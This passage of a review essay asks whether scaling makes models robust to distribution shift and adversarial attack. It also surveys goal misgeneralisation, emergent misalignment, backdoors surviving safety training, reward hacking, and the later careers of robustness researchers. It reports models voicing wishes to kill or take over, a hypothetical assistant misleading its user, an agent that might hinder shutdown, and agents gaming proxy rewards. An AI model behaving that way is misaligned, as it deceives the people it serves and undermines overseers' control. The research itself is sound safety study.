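Closing that gap by scaling would take an extraordinary amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level accuracy would require about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics chips that AI companies were using in 2024. Training their best model took more than $10^{21}$. The details of such a long extrapolation are unreliable, but even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, the same chips would need three years to train a model that sorts tiny images into ten classes. They conclude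 that progress requires better algorithms and architectures, and a definition of attack that excludes invalid images.

Larger-scale adversarial training has worked better on ImageNet. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites AdvXL, a 2024 project that trained a model with about a billion parameters on about five billion examples. The model reached 71% accuracy under attack, more than 10 points above earlier work, and 83.9% on unaltered images. This is good evidence that scale helps image classifiers, but the project scaled up adversarial training, not ordinary pretraining.

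The evidence on ordinary pretraining is harder to interpret. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It measured how often altering an image turned a right answer into a wrong one. This failure rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images, and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Over the whole range of dataset sizes, the trend falls from about 36% to 23%. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so neither figure isolates the effect of data or model size. DINOv2, trained on a carefully selected dataset, had the lowest failure rate, slightly below that of models trained on about 155 times as many images.

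However, these alterations were the same for every model, and included the corruptions of ImageNet-C, the renditions of ImageNet-R, random distortions and patterned masks. Nobody searched for the versions that would most harm a particular network. The study therefore adds to the evidence that scale helps with distribution shift, but we can learn little from it about an adversary who targets one model.

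### Larger language models

A successful attack is harder to define for text, because there may be no single right answer. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) mostly avoided this problem in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* by studying classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam. They fine-tuned models from two families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion), then ran automated attacks on them.

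Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to say which of two words was longer.

Howe and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 chat models were consistently better at refusing harmful requests under attack. But these models had undergone safety training, and the researchers think larger models learn more from each example of it. Someone who compared only finished chat models might therefore credit size alone for a gain that also required targeted training.

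Adversarial training improved robustness much more, and more reliably, than increasing model size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 of the resulting examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mix of these and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in the image experiments. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute to reach the same robustness.

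Larger models also kept most of their robustness when attacks differed moderately from those in training, while small models improved slowly or stopped improving. When the attacks differed more, no model was reliably robust. This resembles CLIP's results on unfamiliar styles, where training on related data helped but did not replace training on the style itself.

An attacker can also spend more compute, so Howe and colleagues compared budgets. They calculated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate, $C_{\text{attack}}$, after the defender has spent $C_{\text{defence}}$ on adversarial training. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the relationship was roughly a straight line:

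$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}, \qquad s < 1$$

If $s$ were 0.5, doubling the defender's compute would increase the compute an attacker needs by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubled their compute would have more than they needed. Attackers had this advantage at every model size in the study, but the whole line moved in the defender's favour as models grew. If that continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it. The experiments stop at about 12 billion parameters, so they can't show whether any current model has reached that point.

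Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) make a stronger claim in *Bigger Is Safer*. They study in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. For a one-layer transformer with a simplified, linear form of attention, they bound the worst-case error $R_\rho$ when an adversary may shift the distribution of tasks by up to $\rho$:

$$R_\rho \le R_0 + C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{N}} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

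$R_0$ is the error without the shift, $d$ is the number of input features, $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt, and $m$ is the size of each attention head, their measure of capacity. They conclude that the largest shift a model can tolerate grows with $\sqrt{m}$, so a model with four times the capacity can tolerate twice the shift.

The formula supports this only up to a point. The third term does not shrink as $m$ grows, so for a fixed number of examples the guaranteed tolerance eventually levels off. The second term also gives weaker support than it appears to, because Zhang and colleagues show that their optimal model makes the same predictions as ridge regression, a standard statistical method whose formula doesn't contain $m$. Capacity enters the proof through a separate scaling assumption.

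Zhang and colleagues also gave 21 real models, with up to 7 billion parameters, prompts in which some examples had the wrong label. Among models that could do the task, those with more capacity generally tolerated more wrong labels, but a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters tolerated slightly more than one with 7 billion (60% against 57%). A model that still answers correctly when most of the labels are wrong is probably relying on what it learned in earlier training and not on the examples. Zhang and colleagues describe this experiment as qualitative and say that tests with real adversarial prompts are still needed.

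### More computation per answer

A model can also use more compute when it answers, by reasoning for longer. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, two of the company's 2024 reasoning models. They write that more pretraining compute alone had brought little or no adversarial robustness, and cite one study in which the two were negatively correlated.

On tasks with an unambiguous right answer, such as arithmetic or looking up a fact on a web page that contained hostile text, the share of successful attacks often fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks. Unlike adversarial training of image classifiers, extra reasoning also improves ordinary performance.

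The results were mixed where the rules were ambiguous. Attackers seeking help with misuse could often word a request so that answering it did not clearly break the rules, and more reasoning could not resolve the ambiguity. In a few other settings, a little extra reasoning at first made attacks more successful.

Zaremba and colleagues say a robust model has to tell instructions apart from other text, have clear rules to follow, know those rules, and apply them correctly to unfamiliar cases. They study only the last of these in their experiments and do not claim to have solved it.

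Two later papers qualify this result. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when the intermediate reasoning was accessible, more of it consistently made the models less robust. A company can reduce this risk by hiding the reasoning, but then part of the protection depends on secrecy. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for instance after adversarial training, and that model size does not explain the difference. This evidence suggests that reasoning adds to targeted training more than it replaces it.

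### Adversaries who adapt

The case that scale helps is therefore stronger than it was for image classifiers alone. Large models learn more from each adversarial example, cope better with variations on an attack, and take more resources to attack. They can also reason about a suspicious input before answering. Preventing harmful answers may be easier than classifying images, because a model that should never explain how to build a bomb doesn't have to decide when doing so would be correct. Many people in the field also point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones.

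Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that this last observation may be true in general, but reply that a lower average failure rate is different from security in the worst case, where they think the field has "barely improved". If each attempt at an attack has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. If a better model cuts the rate to 0.1%, that chance falls to 10%, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to 63%. Having to make ten times as many attempts may be enough to stop a casual user, but not a criminal group that can automate them.

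Real attempts are not independent either, because an attacker learns from the failures. A fixed set of attacks $S'$ contains only some of the possible ones, $S$, so the worst result on it can only understate the real danger:

$$\max_{\delta\in S'} L \;\le\; \max_{\delta\in S} L$$

When only small changes to an image are allowed, automated search comes reasonably close to finding the most damaging one. Rando and colleagues argue that no comparable method exists for language models, since the range of possible inputs has no clear limit and human experts still find better attacks than algorithms do. A defence may therefore score well only because the testers didn't find the right attack. They add that researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. A defence that filters answers in a similar way can score almost perfectly and still let through the harmful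 answers that the judge misses.

In their image study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed GPT-4 the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their best classifier, and it got 44% of them right without any training for the task. The alterations had been chosen to fool the classifier, not GPT-4, so this result doesn't establish that a large general model is far more robust than a specialised one. The researchers warn that scores on a fixed set of images like this don't measure performance under direct attack.

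Companies also add safeguards around their models, such as separate classifiers that check requests and answers. Rando and colleagues agree that these have clearly helped protect users. A safeguard can make a product safer while the model inside stays just as easy to fool, so a product's lower failure rate is not evidence that scale made the model robust. Safeguards also make products harder to study, because outside researchers often can't tell which component stopped an attack or whether the company has changed something since the last test.

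## Does a model that stays capable under shift also keep its intended goal?

Most of the models described so far classify inputs, so they fail under shift by giving a wrong answer. A model that acts can also fail by competently doing something its developers did not intend. Capability robustness means staying competent under shift, and goal robustness means still pursuing the intended goal. Pretraining could improve one without changing the other.

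*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) warned that a model's capabilities might carry over to new situations while its objective does not. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), a short note from the same project, proposed treating robustness as having two dimensions instead of one.

Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In these mazes, an agent that heads for doors behaves exactly like one that heads for anything red. Their behavior differs only in new mazes where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors.

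| | Goal carries over | Goal does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities carry over | The agent finds its way to the blue door | The agent finds its way to a red object that is not a door |
| Capabilities do not carry over | The agent heads for the blue door but gets stuck | The agent heads for a red object but gets stuck |

The top row comes from Hubinger and colleagues, and the bottom row extends their example to agents that can no longer navigate. The two agents in the bottom row are hard to tell apart because neither reaches anything. Better navigation would move both agents up a row but would not move either from the right column to the left.

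### Why a competent failure can be worse

Mikulik considers competent pursuit of the wrong goal generally more dangerous than plain failure. A confused agent mostly achieves nothing, but a capable one with the wrong goal might hinder people who try to shut it down. For some systems, total confusion in a new situation might be preferable.

Suppose an agent heads for the intended goal with probability $q$ and for a wrong one otherwise, and reaches whatever it heads for with probability $c$. Reaching the intended goal is worth 1, and reaching the wrong one does harm $h$. The expected value is

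$$V = c\,\big[\,q - (1-q)\,h\,\big]$$

With $h = 9$ and $q = 0.95$, $V$ is $0.5c$, so a more competent agent does more good. With $q = 0.85$, $V$ is $-0.5c$, and every gain in competence makes the average outcome worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the same point about agents that plan. A better model of the world should help such an agent make fewer mistakes, but if it has learned a biased picture of what is rewarding, it will also plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

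*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both kinds of failure in one agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order, often by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck and achieved nothing. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. It kept following even though its inputs included the penalties.

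Capability failures can also do great harm, for instance when an incompetent system controls a power grid. But a reader's comment on *2-D Robustness* gives another reason to separate them from goal failures, which may get worse with scale while capability failures disappear.

### The CoinRun experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of such goal failures. It used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right next to a wall.

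Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random. The agent could still avoid enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end of the level. It had apparently learned to move right, which had earned full reward in training and was probably easier to learn than seeking the coin. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its capabilities under shift but pursues an unintended goal, even though the training reward was correct.

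An agent heading right often hits the coin by accident, so its success rate can overstate how often it pursues the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training levels greatly reduced the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the 100,000 training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably, and larger shares helped further. A little variation was not enough in a second game, in which a mouse searches a maze for cheese. The cheese was at first always in the top right corner during training. When it was instead spread over a small region near that corner, the agent still relied on location, and this changed only when the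 region was quite large. Going to the corner still brings the mouse close to cheese placed nearby, so these levels contradicted the agent's habit less than levels with a randomly placed coin did.

The CoinRun agent had also learned two different wrong goals, one in the part of its network that estimates future reward and the other in the part that chooses actions. The reward estimates were highest at the end wall, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. But when the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it kept moving right all 114 times it got there. Correcting the estimates might therefore not have corrected the behaviour.

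### Telling a wrong goal from incompetence

People who discussed Mikulik's proposal objected that behaviour alone does not reveal whether an agent has a wrong goal or is bad at pursuing the right one. Langosco and colleagues address this by comparing two explanations of a route $\tau$ through a game. One treats the route as the work of an agent pursuing some reward, and the other as the output of a device with fixed responses. They diagnose goal misgeneralisation if the reward in the new environment is low and, on average,

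$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$$

This method was tested on artificial routes through a small grid. It gave a 99.99% probability that a route to the goal's former location came from an agent, and a 7% probability that a mostly random route did. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

Shah and colleagues use a more practical test, which also works outside reinforcement learning. They call a model capable of a task if a little fine-tuning or a suitable prompt gets it to do the task well. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model is capable of the intended task in the new situation but competently does a different one. "Goal" here describes behaviour, so the model need not explicitly represent a goal.

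Their language-model example uses Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt contained ten example dialogues about sums such as $j + o - 6$, in which the computer asked the user for the values of two unknown letters and then gave the answer. Gopher handled new sums with one or three unknowns well. When there were none, as in $6 + 2$, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the right answer. It could do the arithmetic, but it had picked up the goal of asking at least one question first, even though the prompt told it to give the value once all the variables were known.

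The mistake is harmless, and because Gopher is an old model, it is weak evidence about current ones. Shah and colleagues also point out that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples don't show how common it is.

### What the training signal leaves open

Let $R$ be the intended reward and $R'$ a proxy, such as reaching the right-hand wall. If the two agree in every situation that occurs during training, then every training episode $\tau$ earns the same total under both:

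$$\sum_{s\in\tau} R(s) = \sum_{s\in\tau} R'(s)$$

Reward alone then can't favour an agent that pursues $R$ over one that pursues $R'$. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training made this a mistake, since its developers had never shown it whether shape or colour mattered. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also stresses that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its developers specify the right one perfectly.

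When the training signal doesn't distinguish between $R$ and $R'$, the pretrained weights may still determine which goal the agent learns. Suppose an agent scores each action as $w_c\,c + w_r\,r$, where $c$ is 1 if the action leads to the coin, $r$ is 1 if it leads to the right, and each is otherwise 0. In training $c$ and $r$ are always equal, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount and leaves the difference between them at its pretrained value.

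If the agent starts with $w_c = 0.6$ and $w_r = 0.1$ and training adds 1 to each, it will turn left for a coin on the left, because 1.6 is more than 1.1. If the starting weights are swapped, it will go right and miss the coin. Both agents give the correct training action a score of 2.7, so no test on the training levels can distinguish them. Pretraining can therefore determine which goal a model ends up with, but nothing in this training checks that it is the intended one.

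The starting weights matter less if the feedback itself favours the proxy, just as biased task data can override what an image model learned in pretraining. Shah and colleagues discuss a possible case, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that was fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless but still gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Fine-tuning may have included few harmful questions, so the feedback fitted the goal of always giving an informative answer as well as it fitted the intended goal. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have preferred the harmful answer. In that case the feedback was wrong, and the model learned the behaviour that the feedback rewarded. Shah and colleagues leave open which explanation is right.

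### Do language models already represent what people want?

A serious reply to the argument from ambiguity is that pretraining could make the intended goal easier to learn than an odd proxy. The CoinRun agent learned only from its game, where moving right was an easy rule to find. A large language model has trained on an enormous amount of text in which people explain what they want, complain about misunderstandings and judge each other's conduct, so it may already have a concept that corresponds to the intended goal. If it does, pretraining would usually favor that goal when the training data also fit a proxy, and more pretraining should help.

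This probably makes many crude mistakes less likely, but a model can represent an intention without acting on it. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to book restaurant tables for a user before the COVID-19 pandemic. During the pandemic it knows that she prefers video calls, but it keeps booking restaurants and misleads her about the risk to get her to agree. Its knowledge of people makes it better at persuading her. This is only a thought experiment, but it shows that the reply holds only if fine-tuning makes the model act on its idea of what people want.

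Web text also contains many malicious and careless characters. A model that represents good intentions well should represent bad ones well too, and fine-tuning might strengthen either.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers to programming requests that contained insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that, when asked unrelated questions, the model then expressed a willingness to kill people and a desire to take over the world, although nothing of the kind appeared in the fine-tuning data. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The result tests whether pretraining and safety training give a model stable good intentions, and in this case a narrow dataset was enough to undo them. It isn't strictly goal misgeneralisation, because the training examples were themselves bad.

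Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models. They fine-tuned each one on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code, and repeated this with a second random seed. The models then completed 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another language model rated the completions from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points worse the insecure version scored, and an asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

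| Model | Parameters (billions) | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Seven others | 4–120 | none | none |

Only two of the 12 models showed the effect with both seeds, and each has more than 200 billion parameters. Larger models tended to show a stronger effect ($r = 0.67$). This is evidence against the idea that scale alone preserves a model's intended goal, but the apparent threshold at 200 billion parameters is not sharp. Llama's second run showed a larger effect than either run of Qwen3-235B, and its first run narrowly missed significance, with a difference of 0.99, while a difference of 1.02 was significant for Qwen.

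The threshold also depends on the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B never became misaligned after training on insecure code, but gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on medical data. The rate for an 8-billion-parameter model was between 0% and 9%. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Every dataset caused significant misalignment, and subtle errors caused slightly more than obvious ones. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 26.8% of prompts outside the training topic after medical fine-tuning, 27.3% after sports and 34.5% after finance.

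These percentages are hard to compare because each study chose its own questions and scoring. In the original experiment, the often-quoted rate of 20% came from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions they had registered in advance, the rate was 6%. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. The test also measures capability and coherence, to distinguish damaged models from misaligned ones. They applied it to eight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways.

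Schreiber and Goldstein regard emergent misalignment as an avoidable result of training for too long. With one of the two seeds, for example, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 and showed no significant misalignment until later. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. In the other two, the model kept 75% and 87%. Stopping early is a useful precaution that takes little effort, but to choose the stopping point, developers have to know which behaviour to test for. It was also less reliable for medical data, where it prevented the spread to untruthfulness in 67% of cases.

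### Does safety training generalise better in larger models?

Preliminary evidence suggests that the answer depends on the behaviour. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, models the effort needed to keep a risk at a fixed level as

$$B(N) = a N^{\alpha}$$

where $N$ stands for a model's capability. If the available effort grows in proportion to $N$, scale helps when $\alpha$ is below 1 and hurts when it is above 1. Canale published a plan in advance and then tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The estimate of $\alpha$ was −0.05 for truthfulness and 0.48 for the dispositions that models state about themselves. At 0.48, a tenfold increase in capability triples the effort required, so a budget that grows tenfold is more than enough. For sycophancy the estimate was 0.89, which was too uncertain to count as a gain from scale.

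These results partly support the idea that larger models are easier to steer toward good behaviour. However, the trend for stated dispositions became less favourable among the largest models tested, and a model's statements about itself may not match its behaviour. Canale makes no claim about frontier models.

Canale also planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Safety training removed it quickly when the trigger was known, but otherwise the backdoor survived at four of the five model sizes. A clean model and one with the backdoor behave the same on examples without the trigger, just as the two goals in CoinRun lead to the same behaviour when the coin is on the right. Domingues and colleagues cite a similar finding about emergent misalignment. After some countermeasures, models passed the standard tests but misbehaved again in certain contexts.

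### Plaut's agenda

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* builds a research agenda on the idea that many safety failures occur under distribution shift. Developers would not normally release a system that behaved badly in training, so bad behaviour after release probably results from some difference between training and use. This covers deception as well as ordinary accidents, such as a self-driving car failing to identify a pedestrian away from a crossing. If a model behaves well only under supervision, the relevant shift is from supervised to unsupervised use. Plaut prefers to ask whether good behaviour generalises, because researchers can test this but cannot directly observe a model's "true internal goal".

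Plaut argues that no training set can cover every situation, and that some new situations are ambiguous. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface. If a vase stands in the way, the robot's training data don't show whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. Plaut therefore wants agents to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar or they are uncertain, and then ask for help or do something safe.

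A robot controlled by a pretrained language model would be less likely to break the vase, since web text contains plenty of evidence that people don't want their vases broken. Plaut's argument applies better to situations where even broad data provide no evidence or conflicting evidence, and these are harder to name in advance.

Plaut and colleagues tested the idea on CoinRun by letting the agent hand over control to a mentor for the rest of a level. Two simple rules worked best, though only moderately well. One asks for help when the agent's highest action probability is low, and the other asks at random, with a fixed probability at every step. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than the random rule. Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is too subtle a change for them to detect.

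The fixed-probability rule works because an agent that has spent a long time in a level has probably missed the coin. At 1% per step, the agent asks for help at least once in 39% of levels that last 50 steps and in 87% of those that last 200. Plaut acknowledges that the rule helps only because going to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wrong goal did damage straight away, help would often come too late.

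The agenda deliberately excludes some failures, including privacy problems, harm from interactions between individually safe agents, and faults already present in training that nobody found or fixed. People may also be unable to answer requests from very large numbers of agents. Plaut replies that developers should not use agents in high-stakes settings if they can't at least partly supervise them, but admits that commercial pressure may lead them to do so anyway.

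A more basic objection is that an agent with the wrong goal might avoid asking for help. Plaut answers that the method is meant for training, not for catching misaligned agents later, and that in training it should make the agent uncertain about its objective and so give it a reason to ask. But then the habit of asking has to generalise too. An agent that asks whenever it is uncertain in training might still be confidently wrong about its goal in a situation its training never covered.

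## What did distribution-shift researchers work on next?

Plaut argues for more research on distribution shift, but many of the people who built the field's methods and test sets went on to train, evaluate or attack large models. It is often hard to say whether they left the subject, because much of their newer work pursues questions they were already asking.

### Open models and training data

Because CLIP's training data are private, outside researchers needed their own code and web images to train similar models. A team of 13 released the code, OpenCLIP, in July 2021. Four of the team, John Miller, Rohan Taori, Vaishaal Shankar and Ludwig Schmidt, also co-wrote *Accuracy on the Line* with five others.

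The images came from LAION, an organisation that publishes web datasets and lists Schmidt as a member in *The network*. LAION-5B, its largest collection of the period, has more than five billion image-text pairs. According to Stanford University's *Ludwig Schmidt*, Schmidt's research group created OpenCLIP, LAION-5B and DCLM, a later project on training data for language models.

Researchers who kept studying distribution shift came to depend on these tools. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP models without drawings by filtering LAION's images, and used only OpenCLIP's training code. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used an OpenCLIP model to separate in-support from out-of-support images.

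Author lists in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, and on the researchers' own pages show how often the same people worked together again. The last column lists authors who also published on distribution shift.

| Project | Year | Subject | Authors include |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 2021 | Open code for training CLIP models | Carlini, Dave, Ilharco, Miller, Schmidt, Shankar, Taori, Wortsman |
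| Alpaca | 2023 | A language model that follows instructions | Gulrajani, Hashimoto, Liang, Taori |
| OpenFlamingo | 2023 | Open code for training vision-language models | Gao, Ilharco, Koh, Sagawa, Schmidt, Wortsman |
| DataComp-LM (DCLM) | 2024 | Better training sets for language models | Carmon, Dave, Schmidt, Shankar |
| *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* | 2025 | How language models improve with scale | Fang, Ilharco, Koh, Shankar, Wortsman |

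The study of training data is the clearest link between the old work and the new. Fang, Dave, Schmidt, Shankar and others had traced CLIP's robustness to its training distribution. DataComp-LM examines a similar question for text, namely which data make a better language model.

Schmidt has presented this as a single line of research. He titled a 2024 talk *A data-centric view on reliable generalization: From ImageNet to LAION-5B & DataComp*. When he joined the University of Washington in 2021, its profile *Ludwig Schmidt* listed his interests as reliable methods, datasets and evaluation. Stanford's newer profile adds language models and multimodality (combining images and text, for instance) but keeps "reliable generalization". According to Stanford Data Science's *Meet New SDS Faculty Ludwig Schmidt*, he plans to develop more datasets, including some for AI agents and the sciences.

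The 2025 paper on over-training, listed in dblp's *Mitchell Wortsman*, has a looser connection to the earlier research. Over-training means training a model on more data than is most efficient for its size. Its authors look for trends that reliably predict how over-trained models perform on practical tasks. *Accuracy on the Line* also used an easy measurement to predict a harder one, but it predicted from familiar data to shifted data rather than from small models to large ones.

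### Models that follow instructions

In 2023 Taori co-created Alpaca with a Stanford group that included Percy Liang, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Ishaan Gulrajani. Liang had helped build WILDS, Hashimoto had worked on group DRO, and Gulrajani had built DomainBed with Lopez-Paz.

To build Alpaca, researchers used an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to write example data, then fine-tuned LLaMA, a weaker model from Meta, on it. According to Foundation Capital's *Building the next generation of AI models*, the project cost less than $600 and Alpaca performed at ChatGPT's level. This is an investment firm's description of a podcast guest's work, so it is better evidence of the low price than of the quality.

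Taori's publication list includes two follow-up projects with Gulrajani, Hashimoto and Liang. AlpacaFarm simulates human feedback so that researchers can study methods that learn from it, and AlpacaEval automatically scores how well language models follow instructions. Like DomainBed, AlpacaFarm gives researchers a shared setting in which to compare training methods.

After moving to language models, Taori still worked on what image models learn from text. He co-wrote a controlled study of training with captions, a topic close to the question Fang and Feuer had disputed.

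### Company laboratories

Taori later joined Anthropic's multimodal pretraining team. WiSE-FT's lead author, Mitchell Wortsman, joined the company's pretraining team, according to his own page. Schmidt was on Anthropic's technical staff before he moved to Stanford. These researchers had helped show how much robustness depends on pretraining, which Anthropic does on a very large scale.

Wortsman's doctoral thesis, *Robust and reliable large-scale transfer learning* (2023), was already half about pretraining. The first half covers robust fine-tuning, including weight averaging, and the second covers "reliability" in the sense of whether a large training run works at all. One of his later papers uses small models to study instabilities in training large transformers. Small experiments that predict the behaviour of large models are useful in both robustness and pretraining research, but an unstable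 training run is a very different problem from a classifier that fails at a new hospital.

Shiori Sagawa, who led the work on group DRO and co-led WILDS, is now a research scientist at OpenAI, according to her page, *Shiori Sagawa*. The page doesn't describe her work there, so it's unclear from it whether she still works on distribution shift.

Aleksander Mądry went to OpenAI too. In December 2023, in *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, he described a new team he was building there as part of the company's efforts to make sure advanced AI turns out well. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI moved him in 2024 to a role related to AI reasoning. His study with Cohen-Wang and Vendrow on which shifts pretraining can fix also appeared in 2024, after he had begun building the team. When he left the field, if he did, therefore depends on whether one goes by his publications or his job.

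In *Career Update* (2025), Nicholas Carlini announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years and joining Anthropic for a year to continue his research on adversarial machine learning.

### From image tests to safety research

Dan Hendrycks was the lead author of the papers that introduced ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, and Jacob Steinhardt was a co-author of both. In the 2023 AI safety talk *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks applied ideas from robustness research to models that learn from human preferences.

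Developers often can't write down exactly what they want, so they train a second network to estimate how good the model's behaviour is. They then train the model to score well on this network's estimates. Hendrycks compares this to an adversarial attack, because training in effect searches for behaviour that the scoring network overrates. Researchers call the result proxy gaming or reward hacking.

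He described a way to study this without asking people to judge every answer:

1. Train a strong scoring network on real human comparisons and treat its scores as the correct ones.
2. Have it make synthetic comparisons, and train a weaker scoring network, the proxy, on those.
3. Train a model to score well with the proxy.
4. Score the model with both networks as training continues.

If the proxy's score keeps rising while the stronger network's score falls, the model has learned to exploit errors in the proxy. Researchers can then test whether a more robust proxy delays this. The stronger network also makes mistakes, so the experiment can't detect a model that exploits errors the two networks share.

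Hendrycks had started in safety research about six years earlier with anomaly detection, the recognition of unusual inputs or behaviour. He now proposed using it to catch proxy gaming, for example by sending unusual behaviour to a person for review or making the model fall back on a cautious policy. This is close to what *Concrete Problems* had recommended for models under distribution shift, but the anomaly may now be in the model's own behaviour instead of its input. He also advised safety researchers to concentrate on properties that models don't gain through scaling.

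### Did scaling cause these moves?

Liang has explained his change of direction most fully. He had spent several years showing that language systems with excellent benchmark scores failed on adversarial or unfamiliar inputs. Then OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model that could do many tasks from a few examples in its prompt. In Imbue's *Percy Liang, Stanford* (2024), he recalls deciding that he could keep breaking systems, but "that's not where the action is". He thought it more important to understand the new models, use them and study their effects on society.

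He had given a similar account earlier, on a 2022 episode of the CS224U Podcast, describing himself as a sceptic who came to large language models reluctantly. He was persuaded by how general GPT-3 was. BERT, an influential language model from 2018, had raised scores on many benchmarks, but he would not have started a research centre because of it. By June 2022, the Center for Research on Foundation Models, which he had founded at Stanford about a year before, involved more than 200 students, postdocs and faculty.

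This is good evidence that one leading researcher, Liang, moved away from robustness because of a large pretrained model, but not that he thought the problem was solved. In the 2022 interview, he said his years of work on adversarial examples had left him "very pessimistic" about complete guarantees of robustness for large models. He worried that developers were correcting one bad behaviour at a time while others appeared. When his interviewer pointed out that people can be fooled too, he replied that machines should meet a higher standard.

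Sagawa didn't call the problem solved either. Near the end of her doctorate, she wrote in the summary of her talk *Distributionally Robust Machine Learning* that existing methods fail on the real shifts in WILDS because their key assumption doesn't hold there. She also proposed a method that set new records on several of the datasets. Her last listed paper on the subject, from 2023 with Irena Gao, Pang Wei Koh, Hashimoto and Liang, is about augmentations targeted at particular shifts.

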